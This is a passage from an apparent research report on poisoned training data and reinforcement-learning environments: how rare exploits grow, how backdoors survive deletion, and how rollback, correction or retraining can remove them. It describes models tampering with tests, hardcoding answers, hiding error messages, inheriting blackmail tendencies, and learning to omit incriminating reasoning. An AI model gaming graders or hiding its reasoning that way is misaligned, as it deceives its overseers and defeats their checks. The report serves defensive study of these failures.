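Here κη is a constant for how fast the run learns, and g is how far the behaviour's rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. Beam's developers fitted κη to a single run and found that the equation predicted changes during reinforcement learning better than the behaviour's starting share alone.

If p is zero, nothing happens. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in the clean environments is in that position, which fits the nearly constant rates in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. If p is small and g is positive, growth starts very slowly. Writing c for 2κηg and solving for the time a behaviour takes to go from a share p₀ to one half gives

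T = (1/c) · [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

In units of 1/c, the climb takes about 13 from a starting share of 10%, 108 from 1%, and 1,013 from 0.1%. The behaviour that starts at 0.1% spends almost nine tenths of that time below 1%, where a developer reading a hundred rollouts would often see none of it, and takes over in the last tenth. A grader altered at step 700 could therefore go unnoticed for thousands of steps.

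The same calculation applies in reverse when honest attempts receive more reward. Reducing a behaviour from 50% to 1% takes 108 units, and reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes another 905. Clean reinforcement learning therefore removes most of a visible behaviour quickly but the remainder very slowly.

The equation treats g as fixed, which is not quite right for GRPO. If a rare exploit is the only behavior that earns reward on a task, dividing by the standard deviation raises g to about 10 at a share of 1%, and growth starts sooner. But training can't reinforce the exploit until it appears in a rollout, and at a share of 0.1%, only about one in 125 groups of eight rollouts contains it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models that had to learn when to switch away from a familiar rule. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions in the earlier training text, 9 of 10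 runs learned to use it. When it was rarer, reinforcement learning tended to strengthen whatever the models were already most likely to do.

A residue that earns the same reward as honest work can also get stuck. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours keeps gaining on the other. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explains why: each behaviour's score rises by its probability times its advantage. For an honest share h and a residue s, both earning the top reward r*, this gives

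d/dt ln(h/s) = (h − s)(r* − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward. Honest work gains only while r̄ is below r*, which means only while the model still fails at some tasks. As the failures disappear, the fading stops with some residue left over.

Geodesic also modelled an exploit that always received a reward of 1, while honest work succeeded 80% of the time and averaged 0.8. When the two started out equally common, the exploit became dominant. When the exploit started out rare, the model learned honest work first, then switched to the exploit if training continued long enough. Geodesic stresses that these toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way.

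A strategy with a tiny initial share may still come to dominate if the environments are diverse enough, as *Physics of RL* finds in another toy model. Only coding tasks with weak tests reinforce hiding error messages, but many environments at once could reinforce a general habit of working out what the grader checks.

None of this explains why training on clean rewards in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* strengthened a backdoor that was never directly rewarded. Perhaps the backdoor shared weights with behaviour that did earn reward. Similarly, in one run in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, the model never tried switching for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

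### Countdown-Code

Khalifa and Khan observed a residue growing in a setting where they could count every instance of cheating. The model must combine a list of numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for the solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. Cheating means passing the test without solving the original problem.

Khalifa and Khan asked OpenAI's o4-mini for 16,000 example solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, passed because o4-mini had tampered with the files. Nobody planted these solutions, and the filter kept them because it relied on the same test that the tampering had defeated.

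After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, the models almost never cheated. Cheating rose in the susceptible models within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning on new problems where they could still tamper with the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96.3% of its attempts when it always chose its most likely output. It did not learn to cheat when it went through reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. It also cheated little when Khalifa and Khan removed the cheating examples, fine-tuned it again and repeated the reinforcement learning, and its true success rate then reached about 78%. So for this model, the damage needed both cheating examples in the fine-tuning data and a later environment that rewarded cheating.

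Among the other models, Llama-3.1-8B never started cheating, and two cheated without any fine-tuning. Khalifa and Khan fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. The models started cheating earlier when the share was higher. One model reached a cheating rate of about 80% at all three shares, while the other two levelled off at a lower rate with 5% than with 10% or 20%.

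This seems to conflict with the finding of Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters and their proportion hardly does. Khalifa and Khan point to the small size of their models. Another likely reason is that clean examples never show a model what to do when a backdoor's trigger phrase appears, whereas every honest example in Countdown-Code shows it a different answer to the same kind of problem. If so, clean data should weaken an exploit like hiding error messages more than it weakens a backdoor.

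The form of the cheating hinted at its origin. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test, while a smaller model that had discovered cheating on its own during reinforcement learning changed the target number. This is a weak clue because it compares only two models, but a developer could reasonably check whether an exploit resembles anything in the older training data before blaming the environment where it appeared.

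The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and Khan measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, did so by cheating. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% before any training to 41% after reinforcement learning, mostly through answers hardcoded to fit the visible tests. The models could not rewrite the test as they had in training, so they had learned something more general than that one trick.

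Ordinary coding environments do not seem to have this effect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two models on coding tasks that nobody had deliberately made exploitable. The models scored 0.5% and 6.4% on one test of cheating, compared with 52% and 13% after training in environments that rewarded cheating. A developer who finds an early poison should also check which later environments had weak graders, because those are the most likely to have made it worse.

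### The goblin investigation

The overuse of "goblin" followed a similar path in OpenAI models that millions of people used. The company first measured it in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include the words in a check of verbal tics. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

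Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked which personality settings they came from. By its figures, the Nerdy personality used "goblin" about 78 times as often per response as everything else combined. OpenAI then traced the habit to the Nerdy personality's reward.

Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the habit had already spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, and it could also survive through training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favoured a playful style, some playful answers mentioned goblins, and the model produced more of them. Some of its rollouts then became supervised fine-tuning data, which made the model even more likely to use the word.

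GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched its fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, which a search for goblins alone would have missed. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5. The company reports no training run of GPT-5.5 without those examples, so we don't know how much of the habit came from them.

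OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had been reading models' chains of thought, the notes a model writes before it answers. Rewarding those notes could teach a model to leave incriminating things out of them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI that the effect was probably small. But it adds that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, so any damage could pass to later models and be hard to find.

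### Traits in unrelated text

Filtering the copied text for signs of the unwanted behaviour may not be enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those numbers, became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning.

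The standard explanation, which *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines in a small image model, relies on the two models starting from the same weights. Call those weights θ₀ and let the teacher's be θ₀ + Δ, where Δ includes the unwanted trait. Let D be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some input respond to small changes in the weights. When the student takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs on that input, the step is proportional to DᵀDΔ. Its overlap with Δ is

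Δᵀ(DᵀDΔ) = ‖DΔ‖² ≥ 0

which is never negative, so to a first approximation imitating the teacher on any input moves the student towards the teacher and never away. Between models with different starting weights the argument fails, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) duly found much weaker transfer there.

The formula also suggests which poisons a student will copy. A backdoor that has no effect on ordinary inputs makes DΔ nearly zero on them, so a student that imitates the teacher on clean data should not pick it up. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) found this in image classifiers, where ordinary backdoors worked almost perfectly in the teacher but almost never in the student. The student did pick up a backdoor tied to features common in clean images. Habits and changes of character affect ordinary outputs all the time, so by the same reasoning a student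 should copy them more readily than a well-hidden trigger.

It is not clear how much of this happens in real training. Nief and colleagues found that the cat effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights, and vanished when they trained all the weights. The prompt also mattered. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

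More worrying traits have also passed through data that looked clean. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that student models inherited misalignment from a teacher model even when the students wrote all the text and the teacher only scored the probability of each token, which left no teacher-written text to filter. They also used LoRA, so their result does not answer Nief and colleagues' objection. But they cite an earlier study of production training in which filtering out the reward-hacking episodes failed to prevent later misalignment.

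Agents' records can also carry traits. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models picked up unsafe tendencies from filtered records, including at 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter removed little. The remaining actions were, if anything, more cautious than a normal model's. But the records differed in style from a normal model's, and a simple word-count classifier could tell the two sets apart every time. A developer with a trusted older model could make the same comparison before reusing rollouts, though a difference in style would not prove that they carry a trait.

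### Contaminated parents and reused rollouts

A checkpoint from before the bad environment may still be contaminated, as in the case of GPT-5.5. Its supervised fine-tuning data already contained the goblins, so rolling back to the first step of reinforcement learning would not have helped. The developer would have had to return to a checkpoint from before the fine-tuning and clean the data before retraining. Even that would have worked only if the goblins had not also come from earlier data or a parent model.

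The same problem could arise in the example run if a developer who has gone back to step 7,000 fine-tunes the restored checkpoint on successful rollouts from the model at step 9,000, instead of redoing the 2,000 steps. The model at step 9,000 was trained from that checkpoint, and transfer is strongest between models that share their starting weights. Even if the developer regraded the coding rollouts and discarded those that hide errors, the rest might still pass on a broader change of character. Training all the weights may reduce the risk if the results of Nief and colleagues hold for larger models and other traits, but it would be unsafe to assume they do without testing.

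The developer therefore needs a record of each checkpoint's ancestry as well as its date. The record should list the model that supplied the starting weights, every model that wrote or scored training data, and the version used of each. If the poisoned model is on the list, the entry step is the step at which the run first used its weights, text or scores, even if the run never included the bad environment.

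## Retraining with the bad sources removed or corrected

A developer who has found the entry step still has to decide how much training to repeat and what to do with the bad source when retraining. Deleting the source may not remove the behaviour it caused. In several experiments from 2026, researchers deleted many of the examples they held responsible for a behaviour, retrained, and got nearly the same behaviour back.

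### How much training to repeat

The most thorough option is to start from random weights and repeat every stage without the poison. The developer only has to do this if the poison reached pretraining, directly or through a model that generated pretraining text. If the earlier stages are clean, the developer can repeat the reinforcement learning alone, which takes all 100 units in the example run. Restarting from a clean checkpoint partway through that stage takes fewer units.

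Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to prepare for retraining in advance. Their method, SISA (short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), splits the training data into S shards and trains a separate model on each. Each model receives its shard in R slices, and the software saves the weights before adding a new slice. The finished models vote on every answer. To remove an example, the developer finds the one model that trained on it, reloads the weights from before that slice, and retrains from there. For a single removal, the best possible speed-up over full retraining is

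S(R + 1)/2

which is 510 for 20 shards of 50 slices. With several removals the gain shrinks quickly, because they fall in different shards. Using those settings, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight removals from a dataset of purchases and 1.36 times for 39 removals from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On ImageNet, accuracy also fell by 19.45 percentage points, although starting from pretrained models reduced the loss to about 2 points.

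Sharding does not suit a single reinforcement learning run. The shard models never exchange updates, so a skill learned in one environment could not help in another. Voting among the models works for labels but not for a long series of commands, where each depends on the last. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA to handle requests to delete personal data, and explicitly excluded poisoning. Researchers still develop it for small image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026).

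A developer who can guess which data they may have to remove can arrange the training so that removing it requires little retraining. This idea comes from SISA and could also apply to reinforcement learning, where a developer might introduce the least trusted environments last so that a rollback would discard little of the training.

### When some of the poison stays in the data

Retraining on the remaining data assumes that the remaining data is clean. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when it isn't. They trained image classifiers on data that included manipulated images, then retrained from scratch as if they had found only a fraction

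α = |S_f| / |S_m|

of the bad ones. Here S_m is the set of all manipulated images and S_f is the part the developer has found and removed. They tried values of α from 10% to 100%, with three training runs for each.

One attack added a small white patch to the corner of some images and changed their labels to class zero, so that the model would learn to give that label whenever the patch appeared. It poisoned 500 images, or 1% of the training set, in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. Retraining failed to remove the backdoor even when 80% of the poisoned images had been found, because the roughly 100 that remained were enough to teach it again. The pattern was similar for PCam, a set of lymph node scans, and when the attack poisoned only 0.2% of the training data. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that a backdoor depends more on the number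 of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

In the other attack, Goel and colleagues swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. Retraining improved steadily as they found more of the bad labels. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain the difference by how regular the corruption is. The model learns the same rule from every image with the patch, so it can still learn that rule from a few leftover images. A random wrong label does little damage beyond its own image. In their tests on two image datasets, retraining failed more abruptly the more regular the corruption was.

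*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still gives 80% as the level below which existing methods get rapidly worse. Goel and colleagues found a partial exception, an unlearning method that shrinks the weights most tied to the poison. It removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images known, but it lowered accuracy elsewhere and did nothing for the swapped labels. Better tracing of the poisoned data also helps. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a way to trace poisoned training images from as few as one affected test image, and retraining without the traced images removed several kinds of attack.

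Tracing has been less reliable for language models. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tried to locate bad medical advice in a fine-tuning set by estimating how each example had influenced the model's misaligned answers. On the groups of examples used to develop the method, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the measured effect of removing each group, but on 20 new groups the correlation was −0.05. Asking another language model to read the examples and pick the most harmful ones worked better. It cost a few dollars, while the influence estimates took nearly 12 hours on a high-end GPU. However, a model that reads the examples can only find poison that looks harmful.

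A developer who can remove a whole source has an easier job. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. The model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. When they removed all the financial advice and retrained, the rate fell to 0%. Filtering with a language model judge that found 97.3% of the bad advice worked just as well. Removing a random half of all 12,000 examples lowered the rate only to 13.9%.

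An environment is a source in this sense, because the training records show which environment every rollout came from. So the poison a developer misses is likely to be an entire environment, or an older version of one, instead of scattered examples. Suppose the altered grader also served a second coding environment that nobody suspects. Hiding the error message is a very regular exploit, since the same trick works on hundreds of bugs. Unlike a fixed dataset, reinforcement learning will produce more examples of the trick once one rollout finds it. But a model restored from a clean checkpoint may never try it, and then the second environment would do no harm. Nobody seems to have measured how often each outcome happens, but the result probably depends more on chance than it does in the image experiments.

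### When deleting the right examples changes little

Bad examples are often redundant. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. Deleting a random 20% of the advice before training barely changed this rate, and training on a random 5%, or about 300 examples, produced the whole effect. Deleting the 20% that seemed most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, while deleting the 20% that seemed least influential raised it to almost 55%.

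Rosser and Lee found something more surprising when they tried to filter out ordinary habits. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 25,000 documents, about 1% of its usual fine-tuning data, and chose seven behaviours that became more common:

- using bold text
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
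- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests

They then ranked the documents by their likely contribution to each behaviour. The ranking methods included a language model judge, a classifier that uses the model's internal activations, and a method based on gradients. For each ranking, they deleted the top 10% or 25% of documents, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of deleting the same number at random.

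Filtering had a clear effect only on refusal. For the other six behaviours, the document rankings generally did no better than chance. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the top-ranked 10% did not make the model say it less. One training run failed to turn the model into a working assistant, which made the filter seem to have removed the references to ethical frameworks.

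Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly brings out an assistant character that the model has already learned, along with its habits. Training on coding problems alone produced the same six behaviours, though some were weaker. It did not increase refusal, which appeared only when they added the documents their rankings had linked to it.

Readers have objected that the title is too broad, because the experiments cover only fine-tuning and the results don't apply to filtering pretraining data. The experiments were also small, and their baseline was the model before fine-tuning, which gave a usable assistant's answer only 14.5% of the time. Part of the measured change was therefore just the model learning to answer questions. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold formatting from the training documents and found that the model used bold as often as before, but in a reader's quick replication,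 stripping it from the right documents did reduce the model's use of bold. The replication also found bold text in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original, perhaps because the test questions were different.

These results are weaker evidence about poisoning than the title suggests. The same filtering methods mostly worked on the risky financial advice, which had taught the model something new. If clean environments would have brought out a behaviour anyway, removing the poison cannot be expected to remove it. Before blaming a bad environment, a developer could check whether the behaviour also appears in a model trained without that environment.

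In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2026) studied traits that one model inherits from another. They fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from different teacher models. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student tended to doubt that the year was 2026, and it often resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits were much weaker when the answers came from other model families. A third trait, expressing distress after being told repeatedly that it was wrong, did not depend much on the teacher.

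They then looked for the prompts responsible, which were the 734 where an answer mentioned a date for the confusion about dates, and the 540 where an answer involved role-play for blackmail. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with another teacher's removed the trait, but dropping the same prompts had almost no effect, apparently because Gemini's other answers carried enough of the trait to preserve it. These results are preliminary, and the blackmail result is less specific than it looks, because almost every replacement they tried changed the blackmail rate. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate attack that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including paraphrasing every example.

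Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares deletion and correction in preference training. OLMo 2 learns from about 378,000 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better. During this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Nobody had planted this behaviour, but in many of the pairs Goodfire traced it to, the answer marked as better was the one that complied.

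Goodfire deleted the 30,000 most suspicious pairs and repeated the preference training, which reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead of deleting them reduced it by 78% and slightly lowered the model's score on a mathematics test. But Epifano points out that swapping beat deletion only with 30,000 pairs, the largest number Goodfire changed.

Removing whole sources worked best. Twenty language models had written the answers, and leaving out every pair that involved the four worst models reduced the behaviour by 84%, with no significant loss in mathematics. Of these tests, this is the closest to dropping an environment. It still required identifying the right models, and Goodfire's four ranking methods each produced a different set of four.

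### Correcting the same examples

Epifano made the most direct comparison between deletion and correction. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. Before training, he chose a random quarter of the bad advice and either left it alone, deleted it, or replaced each answer with a correct one written by another language model. He trained each version three times, for 857 steps each time. He then asked the models 56 questions, 20 times each, and a judge model marked the misaligned answers.

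With the data untouched, 28.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned. The rates after deleting or correcting part of the bad advice were:

| Share of bad advice treated | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting 25% of the bad advice beat deleting the same share by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 13.2). At 10%, the difference could be due to chance. Deleting 25% had no clear effect, but three runs are too few to rule out a small one. Correction also beat deletion by 5.1 points on a Gemma model and by 14.9 points with bad financial advice.

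The content of the new answers seems to matter. When Epifano had the bad advice reworded but kept its errors, the rate was 29.6%, no better than leaving the advice unchanged. The correct answers supplied with the original dataset worked about as well as the newly written ones.

Correct answers to different questions also help. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice and adding correct answers to new medical questions gave 23.1%, about halfway between deletion and correction. Adding good answers to questions about subjects like bicycles and pets, without deleting anything, gave 22.7%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from adding good examples, but correcting the original answers also improved the model's medical answers. At the 25% level, they scored 12.9 points higher on a 100-point scale after correction than after deletion. Standard multiple-choice medical tests showed almost no difference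 between the models, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed both the damage and the improvement.

Epifano also tested reward hacking, which is closer to the poisoned grader. He trained the Qwen model on 605 examples of an assistant gaming the stated criteria for a task, mixed with 605 ordinary examples. Its average hacking score on 150 new tasks rose from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples left the score unchanged. Replacing them with honest answers to the same tasks gave a score 21 points lower than deleting them did. Honest answers to other tasks worked about equally well.

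This was a large improvement, but it narrowly missed the 21.3 points that Epifano had set in advance as the threshold for success. The model still cheated far more than it had before training. Because it never became broadly misaligned, the test shows only that correction reduced the hacking.

The comparison favours correction partly because every version left at least half of the poison in the data. With that much left, the model hardly needs the deleted examples to learn the bad behaviour, while correct answers counteract the poison that remains. Deletion looks much better when it is complete, as when Rosser and Lee removed all the financial advice. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and Khan's main model also cheated little after they removed all the cheating examples and retrained.

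### When clean examples make a backdoor stronger

Adding clean examples can backfire if the remaining poison has a trigger that the clean examples lack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, still answered in English. When they added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

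The clean lists showed the model what was special about the poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, and a stripped-down version captures the idea. Suppose the strength of the unwanted behaviour is

sa + b

where a is the weight the model gives to the task, b is the weight it gives to the trigger, and s is how prominent the task is compared with the trigger. Training on poisoned examples alone requires sa + b = 1. Many values satisfy this, and training that prefers small weights picks the pair with the lowest a² + b², which gives b = 1/(s² + 1). If s is 3, b is only 0.1, so the trigger has little effect on unrelated questions. Clean examples of the same task have no trigger and should not show the behaviour, which requires sa = 0. That forces a to 0 and b to 1, and the trigger now produces the behaviour at full strength.

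Replacing only part of the poison can have the same effect. In another of their tests, with 30,000 lists in total, the model never answered in German when all the lists were poisoned. When 30% were poisoned, it answered in German for 58.7% of prompts that mentioned Michael. A developer who began with the fully poisoned set and replaced 70% of it with clean lists for other users would have created a working backdoor. Correcting the answers but keeping the prompts should be safer, because the corrected lists would still mention Michael and would teach the model not to answer in German when it sees the name. This is an inference from the regression model, and it holds only if the trigger is in the prompts that the developer keeps.

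The effect also appeared with reward hacking. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gamed tasks, each with a system prompt that asked it to pass the grading script by any means. When the model was trained only on these examples, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned. When clean answers under a normal prompt made up four fifths of the data, the figure rose to 15.7%, while answers under the normal prompt stayed about as safe as before.

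The German effect vanished when Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger from the poisoned lists, and it appeared only with a minimum number of those lists. The danger therefore comes from leaving in enough poisoned data with a distinguishing feature. Epifano did not plant a trigger or test for this kind of conditional behaviour, so his corrected models may have been less safe than their scores on ordinary questions suggested. An environment usually has a recognisable format, such as a particular system prompt or set of tools, which could act as a trigger even if nobody intended it to.

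### Dropping, fixing or replacing an environment

Deleting a poisoned environment means leaving it out of the rerun. Correcting it means restoring the grader and running the same tasks again. Adding correct answers to other questions corresponds to replacing the environment with a different one. None of the experiments above compares these choices in reinforcement learning, and Epifano leaves open whether his results would hold there.

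In reinforcement learning, a restored grader can only reward correct answers the model finds, whereas corrected fine-tuning data supplies them. For the easier bug from the first section, three of eight rollouts fix the fault, one hides the error message and four fail. With the altered grader, the honest fixes and the exploit each had an advantage of +1. With the restored grader, only the three fixes earn a reward, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The fixes now get about +1.29, while the exploit and the four failures get −0.77. Training now favors the fixes over the exploit, but it discourages hiding the message no more than it discourages an honest attempt that failed.

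On the harder bug, where no rollout fixes the fault, the model learns nothing from the restored grader. Until the model can solve some tasks like this, fixing the environment has the same effect on the weights as dropping it. The developer could first supply worked solutions through supervised fine-tuning, which would be closer to Epifano's corrections. Those solutions would have to come from a trustworthy source, since any written by the poisoned model could pass on its habits.

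The choice between dropping and correcting bad environments also depends on the starting checkpoint. If the developer restarts from a clean checkpoint and has found every bad environment, the model has no exploit to unlearn, and dropping those environments should be enough to keep their poison out. Correcting them would mainly preserve the skills they were supposed to teach. It would also give the model some practice at honest fixes, which might help if another environment with a weak grader remained. That last benefit is an inference from the fine-tuning experiments.

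If an environment is dropped and the total number of steps stays the same, the other environments supply more of the rollouts, so any undetected flaw in them gets more chances to affect the model. A replacement environment can supply the missing rollouts and teach similar skills, but its grader needs the same scrutiny as the original's.

The best choice depends on what the attacker changed. If the version log shows a single edit to the grader and the developer has a trusted copy of the original, restoring that copy and rerunning the tasks seems best, because the bugs themselves were worth learning from. If the attacker planted poisoned prompts, as Guo and colleagues did, a better grader would not remove the trigger, so the developer should leave those prompts out. If nobody can establish everything the attacker changed, dropping the whole environment and looking for a replacement is safer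 than repairing only the part someone noticed.

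## Corrective training on the affected model

Rollback and partial retraining both discard training that the developer has already paid for. To keep that training, the developer can start from the weights at step 9,000 and train the bad behaviour out of them. This preserves the skills the model learned in the clean environments, and it can take little compute. Epifano removed most of the visible misbehaviour from a poisoned model in an eighth as many steps as the poisoned training had taken. But the repaired model is still built on poisoned weights, so the developer has to judge from its behaviour how much of the poisoning's effect remains.

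### Good examples and repaired environments

The simplest form of corrective training is supervised. The developer collects tasks with good answers, such as bugs with honest fixes, and trains the model to imitate them. At each position in an answer, the model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If token k has probability p_k, one training step pushes its score by an amount proportional to

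1 − p_k if k is the token in the good answer

−p_k if k is any other token

Training on good examples lowers the score of a token that would start an edit hiding the error message, in proportion to how likely the model is to write that token. The effect therefore weakens as the exploit becomes rarer. It is also limited to the points that the good examples pass through. Elsewhere, the exploit changes only as a side effect, because the model uses the same weights in many contexts.

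The developer can also restore the grader and continue reinforcement learning from step 9,000. Because the model writes its own attempts, this training can correct exploits that nobody thought to cover with an example, but it needs some attempts to fix the bug honestly. If the model now hides the error message in all eight attempts at a bug, the restored grader gives them equal rewards, and the group has no effect on the weights. Only about 8% of groups contain an honest fix when honest fixes make up 1% of attempts, compared with 83% when they make up 20%. A model that has switched completely to an exploit may therefore keep using it long after the developer has fixed the grader.

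A short supervised stage beforehand, like the worked solutions suggested earlier for hard bugs, would bring honest fixes back into the model's attempts.

### What a lower rate can mean

Either method should lower the rate of misbehaviour on the developer's tests. That rate is a weighted average:

m = Σ w_c · o_c · t_c

The sum runs over the contexts c that the tests cover. For each context, w_c is the share of tests in that context, o_c is the chance that the misbehaviour is possible there, and t_c is the chance that the model chooses it when it is possible.

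If the repair removed the behaviour, t_c falls to the level of a clean model in every context. If it only suppressed the behaviour, t_c falls in contexts that resemble the corrective training but stays high in others. If someone closed the loophole, the model may have lost only the opportunity, in which case o_c falls but t_c does not. The measured rate m falls in all three cases. After suppression, for example, the model might still hide error messages in 40% of attempts on projects that use one particular testing tool. If those projects make up one test in 200, m is 0.2%, which is easy to mistake for noise.

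### Short repairs that worked

The best-known repair of this kind comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then trained it on correct data for 35 steps of four examples each, and tested it with 44 prompts on subjects such as health, money and power. After training on secure code, only one answer (0.1%) was misaligned, and it was ambiguous. When they trained the model on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

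Their analysis of the model's internal activations suggests why so little data was enough. They found a pattern that is active in text by morally questionable characters and that became stronger in every misaligned model they examined. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and damping it made the misaligned models behave better. If bad data mostly brings out a character that the model had already learned in pretraining, a small amount of good data could plausibly suppress it. An exploit that the model found by trial and error during reinforcement learning may be harder to remove, because there may be no such existing pattern to suppress.

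The repair was also less complete than the headline figures suggest. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original domain does more to reverse the bad fine-tuning, while training in another domain mainly suppresses its spread. If so, in the altered-grader case, training on general good conduct could improve the model's character but still leave it hiding error messages.

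Wang and colleagues caution that their results do not show that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misbehaviour. They also produced broad misalignment in o3-mini through reinforcement learning with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers. That setup is much closer to a poisoned environment, but they tested the repair on the fine-tuned GPT-4o.

Epifano compared different kinds of repair data. He took the models he had trained on bad medical advice and trained them for another 107 steps on 1,712 examples. He ran each repair on three models.

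| Data used for the repair | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Correct answers to the poisoned questions | 2.4% |

Training on ordinary chat undid about half of the damage, and training on correct medical answers undid most of the rest. The gap between corrections and chat was 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2). The developer apparently does not need to find the exact examples that caused the damage if the repair covers the same subject. Neither medical repair fully restored the original model, which gave misaligned answers 0.45% of the time and scored 85.5 out of 100 on medical questions kept out of training. The repaired models scored 10.5 and 12.8 points lower on those questions.

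When Epifano mixed the same 1,712 corrections into the poisoned data before training, the rate fell only to 19.5%, probably because the model saw good and bad advice side by side. In the repair, the good advice came last, with no bad advice alongside it. This is encouraging for a developer who discovers the poison late, but a repair that works because it comes last may weaken if the model is trained further. Epifano did not test this, and leaves open whether the model lost the tendency or only stopped showing it.

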